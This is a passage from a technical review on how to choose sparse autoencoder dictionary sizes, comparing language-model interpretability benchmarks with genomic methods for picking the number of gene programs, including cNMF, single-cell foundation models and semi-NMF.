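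They found similar trends in Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs with 16,000 to 1 million features that Google published for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. As dictionary size increased, the predictions and descriptions improved, while absorption and the results of both tests that switch off features got worse. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the scores into one number, because any weighting would be arbitrary. The best overall dictionary size would depend on that weighting.

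In their own comparison, every SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The features in the larger dictionaries therefore had less training on average, which may explain part of the decline.

### Narrow targets and broad ones

Hatua and colleagues found that suppressing features worked better with a larger dictionary in the bigger models they tried. Karvonen and colleagues, who used even bigger models, found that switching features off usually worked worse with a larger dictionary. The results may differ because the tests had different targets. A larger dictionary splits features, which helps isolate a very narrow target such as an invented author but scatters a broad one such as gender over many features.

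If this explanation is right, a researcher should match the dictionary size to how specific the target is. That would agree with Templeton and colleagues' finding that rarer concepts get their own feature only in larger dictionaries. But the two studies also differ in their models, SAEs, training text and methods of suppression. Testing the explanation would require removing both narrow and broad targets with the same set of SAEs.

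### How reliable are the scores?

Choosing a size by its score makes sense only if the score is accurate enough to separate the sizes. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked this by running the SAEBench tests five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. From the variation, Chanin calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is unlikely to be chance:

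| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a concept from one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Recognising a concept from one feature, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Predicting where a feature fires from its description | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Removing a misleading association, 10 features switched off | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Disrupting one concept but not others, 50 features switched off | 0.094 | 0.083 |

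Karvonen and colleagues used the five-dataset version of the recognition test. They may have seen little difference between sizes because the test was too noisy to detect one. The 113-dataset version could detect a difference about nine times smaller, so the comparison is worth repeating with that version.

The tests that switch features off have a more serious problem, which is that they can give better SAEs lower scores. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with known features. On the test for misleading associations, better SAEs tended to score higher when 10 features were switched off (rank correlation 0.65) but lower when 500 were (−0.64). Even with 10 switched off, an SAE built from the true features scored below 11 of the trained ones. On Gemma 2 2B, the scores with 500 features switched off fell as training went on. A lower score for a larger dictionary is therefore weak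 evidence that its features are worse. Chanin did not vary the dictionary size or examine the absorption test, so these results do not affect the evidence that absorption increases with size.

Noise also makes it easy to tune the size to a task by accident. If five dictionary sizes are equally good, the best of their five scores will on average be about 1.16 standard deviations above the true value, and the researcher will conclude that one size is better than the rest. Chanin found a similar problem when comparing four variants of Matryoshka SAEs, each trained with three seeds. On several tests, a different variant scored best with each seed. Anyone who chooses a size by its score should therefore train several seeds at each size and report the final result on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

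### Descriptions and gene sets

Descriptions written by a language model are a weaker check on SAE features than gene-set enrichment is on gene programs. The Gene Ontology existed before Kotliar and colleagues ran cNMF, so a program either matched one of its sets or didn't. A language model is given examples of where a feature fires and writes a description to fit them, which can be an odd combination such as "blue squares, and the word 'Tuesday'". Because there is no fixed list of possible descriptions, researchers can't correct for the number tried the way they can with gene sets.

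The description has to predict where the feature fires on other text, which rules out many bad descriptions. In SAEBench, a language model reads 14 passages, 10 chosen at random and 4 in which the feature fires, and uses the description to identify the ones where it fires. But a feature for a single word is easy to describe and to test this way. Scores could rise with dictionary size because the features become narrower, even if they reveal nothing new about the model.

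Biologists also interpret programs after finding them. Kotliar and colleagues looked at the genes in one program and named it "synaptogenesis", the formation of connections between neurons. The program was also enriched for several relevant gene sets, but they still called their interpretations of the new programs speculative.

### A concept list fixed in advance

SAE researchers could get closer to gene-set enrichment if, before training any dictionaries, they listed concepts with labelled examples and decided how well a feature must match a concept. For each dictionary size, they would then count the concepts that have at least one matching feature. Each concept would count once, as pathways do in *ADAGE signature analysis*, so splitting a feature would not raise the total.

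The list should contain both broad and narrow concepts, such as "animal", "dog" and individual breeds, and the researchers should report results for each level separately. If a larger dictionary gained features for breeds but lost the one for "animal", a single total could hide the change. They should also record how common each concept is, since rare concepts are less likely to have a feature at any dictionary size.

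A larger dictionary offers more features to compare with each concept, so some matches will improve by chance. As a control, researchers could replace each concept with a random group of equally common words and count the matches again. They could also use half of the real concepts to choose the size and the other half to test the chosen dictionary.

The list would still reflect what its writers considered important. A list of broad concepts would probably favour a smaller dictionary than a list of breeds would. Using the list to choose the size is reasonable if the researchers want the SAE for those concepts, but another method may then work better. Karvonen and colleagues note that other methods beat SAEs on several of their tasks, and researchers with labelled examples can train a classifier for a concept directly. SAEs are more useful for finding concepts that nobody listed. A count of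 listed concepts can guide the choice of size for that purpose only if the unlisted ones behave similarly.

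## What happens when each method is applied to the other's data?

Some researchers have trained SAEs on neural networks that model gene expression, and others have used matrix factorization on the activations of language models. No published study appears to choose an SAE's dictionary size with a genomic criterion for K. The existing studies still give some idea of how such a criterion might perform, because they tried several sizes or compared features across methods.

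### Simulated cells with 100 programs

Simulated data provide the clearest test, because the true number of programs is known. Schuster (2025), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, simulated cells with 20,000 genes and 100 programs. Each cell starts with a random strength for every program. The simulation adds a shift for one of three experimental batches, then switches off the programs that the cell's type doesn't use, which is about 70% of them. If x″ⱼ is the final strength of program j, the cell's gene values are

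y = Σⱼ mⱼ x″ⱼ, for j = 1 to 100

Here mⱼ has a 1 for each of the roughly 2,000 genes in program j and a 0 for the rest. The data are a sum of programs, as NMF assumes, with no noise added to the sum. The table of cells and genes therefore has rank 100, and the error of a singular value decomposition would fall to zero at 100 components. A plot of error against K would make the right number obvious.

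Schuster used an ordinary autoencoder to compress each cell's gene values into a short vector, called an embedding, and trained the SAEs on the embeddings rather than the gene values, much as SAEs are trained on a language model's activations. In one SAE that Schuster examined closely, the embedding had 150 dimensions and the dictionary had 15,000 features, of which 11,849 were active. No one could infer from that number that there were 100 programs. Some of the extra features track single genes.

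Even the smallest dictionary for this embedding had 3,000 features, 30 times the number of programs, so the study can't show whether choosing the size by error or stability would have led to 100. To find out, someone would have to train SAEs with, say, 25 to 400 features on the same embeddings.

Schuster also compared SAE features with the components from simpler methods. These are the highest correlations with the program strengths at each stage of the simulation:

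| Method | Final strengths | Before switching off programs | Before the batch shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, average over four sizes | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Singular value decomposition | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Independent component analysis | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Schuster concludes that SAEs are no better than simple methods at recovering variables one already knows to look for. Principal component analysis can return at most 150 components from a 150-dimensional embedding, yet it did about as well as SAE dictionaries with thousands of features. The comparison didn't include NMF or cNMF.

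A further test was whether features were linked to the right genes. On average, the best-matching feature covered 75% to 95% of a program's genes, depending on the similarity threshold for counting a feature and a gene as linked. But at the loosest threshold, 80% of all feature–gene pairs counted as linked, so a feature chosen at random would cover about 80% of any program.

Schuster tested a wider range of dictionary sizes, from 8 to 4,000 features, in a small simulation with five genes, three hidden variables and a four-dimensional embedding. Plain ReLU SAEs best balanced recovering the variables with avoiding duplicates at 20 to 200 features, with one to five features for each variable. The best size was therefore 7 to 67 times the number of hidden variables, which is too wide a range to help much in estimating that number.

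TopK SAEs did worst, and they produced more duplicates as the dictionary grew. But Schuster set k to between 5% and 100% of the dictionary size, so larger dictionaries also had more active features. In a language model SAE with 16,384 features, 5% would be about 820 active features per token, far above the usual range. The result is therefore weak evidence about TopK SAEs as people normally train them.

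### Choosing a size for real cells

Nobody knows the number of programs in real cells, so researchers have chosen dictionary sizes by other means. Schuster trained an SAE with 10,000 features on multiDGD, a model of human bone marrow cells whose embeddings have only 20 dimensions. Schuster chose a large dictionary, preferring duplicate features to missed signals. About 5,300 features were active, and 44 of them were classed as features of red blood cell development because they were stronger on average in that lineage and rose steadily from stem cell to mature cell.

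Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, compared several sizes. They trained TopK SAEs on cell embeddings from two pretrained models, scVI and scGPT, using two collections of immune cells, Tabula Sapiens and the Cross-tissue Immune Cell Atlas. These are the results for scVI, whose embeddings have 50 dimensions:

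| Features | k | Explained variance, Tabula Sapiens | Explained variance, Cross-tissue Atlas | Active features, Tabula Sapiens | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 199 | 0.0001 |
| 500 | 8 | 0.988 | 0.982 | 489 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 0.991 | 0.992 | 972 | 0.0001 |
| 2,000 | 32 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 1,634 | 0.0005 |
| 5,000 | 80 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 4,108 | 0.0005 |

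Claye and colleagues chose 500 features for scVI because dictionaries of 2,000 and 5,000 features had more dead features and fewer important genes per feature. To find the important genes, they took a cell in which the feature was active, replaced one gene's value at a time with its value in a similar cell where the feature was inactive, and measured how much the feature's strength changed. The number of important genes per feature is the closest thing in these studies to a genomic criterion for dictionary size. Counting them is similar to OptICA's test for single-gene components, although Claye and colleagues don't present it that way.

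The dead features are weaker evidence because they became common at 2,000 features, where the learning rate also rose fivefold. Claye and colleagues say the learning rate seems to matter a lot for dead features.

One can also apply the knee method to their published figures. For scVI, it gives 500 features on Tabula Sapiens and 1,000 on the Cross-tissue Atlas. For scGPT, where they tried sizes from 1,000 to 10,000 and chose 5,000, it gives 5,000 on both. The agreement with their choices is weak evidence for the method, because they tried only four or five sizes, which left just two or three possible answers between the ends of the curve. They also raised k in step with the dictionary size, so the curve mixes the effects of both. With 5,000 features, k was 80, more than the 50 dimensions of the embedding, so near-perfect reconstruction is unsurprising.

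### Agreement between models, datasets and methods

A correct dictionary for a set of cells should not depend much on which model supplied the embeddings. Schuster tested this by embedding the same bone marrow cells with Geneformer, a model pretrained on tens of millions of cells, and training a second SAE of the same size on those embeddings. Together, its features matched all 2,499 Gene Ontology sets that the multiDGD SAE's features had matched, plus 97 more.

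The individual features agreed much less than the lists, which were nearly identical. Schuster paired the features one to one and, for each pair, divided the number of gene sets that both matched by the number that either matched. The average was 0.16. There is no baseline for unrelated features, so it's hard to say how low this is. A large enough dictionary can cover most of a catalogue whatever its individual features are, so counting the gene sets it covers may stop distinguishing between sizes once the dictionaries are large.

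Schuster also repeated the training on multiDGD with three random seeds. The number of active features varied by a few dozen at most, but the runs may still have learned different features.

Claye and colleagues compared features across the two collections of immune cells by matching the decoder vectors of SAEs trained on each. This is similar to checking whether a gene program recurs in other tumours. Features from scVI agreed better than those from scGPT, possibly because scGPT's inputs from the two collections had only 250 genes in common. Some matched features had the same biological meaning but few of the same genes. In one pair, the two features shared none of their ten most important genes, but those genes belonged to the same family, so a comparison based on shared genes would have missed the match.

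Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained SAEs on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT, treating each gene in a cell as a token. Only 0.2% of Geneformer features had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with any of the top 50 components of a singular value decomposition. Kendiukhov takes this as evidence that SAEs find structure that linear methods miss, but the figure was almost certain to be low. If features are at right angles to one another, at most two can be that close to the same component, because their squared cosines with it can't add up to more than 1. The 50 components could then match at most 100 of the 4,608 features in a layer, or about 2%.

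Kendiukhov also grouped features that tend to fire together. Geneformer averaged 7.8 groups per layer and scGPT averaged 6.3, although scGPT's dictionaries were less than half the size. Kendiukhov suggests that biology determines the number of programs more than the model does. The number of groups might depend less on dictionary size than the number of features does, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dictionary size, because the two sets of SAEs came from different models and different cells. Kendiukhov also used only one value of the grouping algorithm's resolution setting, which controls how fine the groups are. A better test would vary the dictionary size on one model and check whether the number of groups stays the same at several resolutions.

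In Kendiukhov's SAEs, 52% of features for Geneformer and 31% for scGPT matched known gene sets. Kendiukhov also tested the features against Perturb-seq experiments that turned down 100 genes, including 48 that regulate others. The Geneformer features that responded matched the regulator's known targets for only 3 of these 48. Training the SAE on more varied tissues raised this to 5, with five regulators gained and three lost. Kendiukhov attributes the poor result to Geneformer itself, but all the SAEs had four times as many features as dimensions, so we don't know whether another size would have done better.

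None of these studies compares SAE features with cNMF programs from the same cells, which would be the most direct check on whether the two methods find the same things.

### Why language model activations need semi-NMF

Plain NMF can't reproduce the negative numbers in a language model's activations, a problem that doesn't arise with gene counts. If an activation has an entry of −2, the closest NMF can get is 0, however many parts it has.

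Semi-NMF lifts the restriction for the parts only. If A has one column per token, then

A ≈ ZY, with Y ≥ 0

Each column of Z is a feature whose entries can be positive or negative, so a feature can raise some neurons and lower others. Y holds each feature's strength on each token, which can't be negative, so features can only be added. Two activations that point in opposite directions therefore need two features, as they would in an SAE.

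*A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) uses semi-NMF for this reason on a model that handles both images and text. It also penalises the sum of the strengths, which makes the method very similar to an SAE without an encoder. The method should therefore have the same tendency to combine features.

The extra freedom has a cost for anyone who wants to choose K by stability. Suppose a factorization has two features, z₁ and z₂, with strengths y₁ and y₂. Then

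y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ = (y₁ + y₂)z₁ + y₂(z₂ − z₁)

The right-hand side is another valid factorization, with features z₁ and z₂ − z₁ and strengths that are still non-negative. Plain NMF allows it only if z₂ − z₁ has no negative entries, but semi-NMF always allows it. Without a further constraint, semi-NMF therefore has many equally good solutions at every K, so disagreement between runs would not mean that K was wrong.

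### Semi-NMF compared with SAEs

*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) adds such a constraint. They factorize the activations of MLP neurons and keep only the 1% of neurons with the largest weights in each feature, or 5% in GPT-2 Small. This should discourage combined features, since a "blue square" feature would need the neurons for both "blue" and "square". An SAE's sparsity limit instead applies to the number of active features, which encourages combined features.

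The semi-NMF experiments used K = 100, 200, 300 and 400 on GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The data were 200 sentences written to illustrate 20 concepts. A language model described each feature, then wrote some new sentences that fit the description and some that didn't. More than 75% of the semi-NMF features responded more strongly to the sentences that fit. On this test, semi-NMF did about as well as published SAEs and better than SAEs with 100 features trained on the same sentences. It did better than both kinds of SAE at steering, which means strengthening a feature to make the model write about the feature's concept.

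These results don't show that a few hundred features are enough for a language model. The factorization only had to describe 200 sentences, while the published SAEs had to cover general text. SAEs with 100 features are also unusually hard to train on so little data, and Shafran and colleagues struggled to find settings that avoided both dead features and overly dense ones.

Scores generally rose with K but fell at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Shafran and colleagues suggest that K may have exceeded the number of meaningful concepts at that layer. A criterion for K should detect this kind of signal, but the explanation is hard to check because the sentences illustrated 20 labelled concepts and an unknown number of others. Even K = 100 may have been too large or too small.

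Semi-NMF got similar scores on language models with three different ways of choosing the starting values. No results were reported on whether the features themselves matched, so the method's stability on language models remains largely untested.

### How features merge as K falls

To see how features at different levels of detail are related, Shafran and colleagues factorized the activations with K = 400, then factorized the resulting features with K = 200, and repeated this with K = 100 and K = 50. In GPT-2 Small, features for individual days merged into features for parts of the week and then into one for days of the week, which is the reverse of feature splitting.

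Some features must merge when 400 have to fit into 200. In a larger test of whether merged features have a meaningful effect on the model's output, Shafran and colleagues strengthened each feature and recorded which tokens became more likely. In Llama 3.1 8B, a merged feature promoted 46% of the tokens that its component features promoted, compared with 5% for unrelated features. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 37% and 0%. Some overlap was to be expected, however, because a merged feature necessarily shares neurons with its components. Measuring the overlap for randomly merged features would be a fairer control.

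The weekday features share a core of neurons, and each also has neurons of its own. In GPT-2 Large, strengthening the shared neurons raised the scores of all seven days. Strengthening the neurons specific to one day raised that day's score and lowered the other days' scores in 40 of 42 cases. Shafran and colleagues argue that feature splitting may therefore reflect how the model builds specific concepts from general ones, and need not be a by-product of SAE training.

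If so, a small dictionary with one weekday feature and a large one with seven can both describe something the model uses. A similar test might help with doubtful splits in an SAE. If "blue square" only combines two other features, strengthening the neurons for "blue" and "square" should account for its whole effect. If the model represents blue squares as a separate concept, we would expect some neurons to respond specifically to them.
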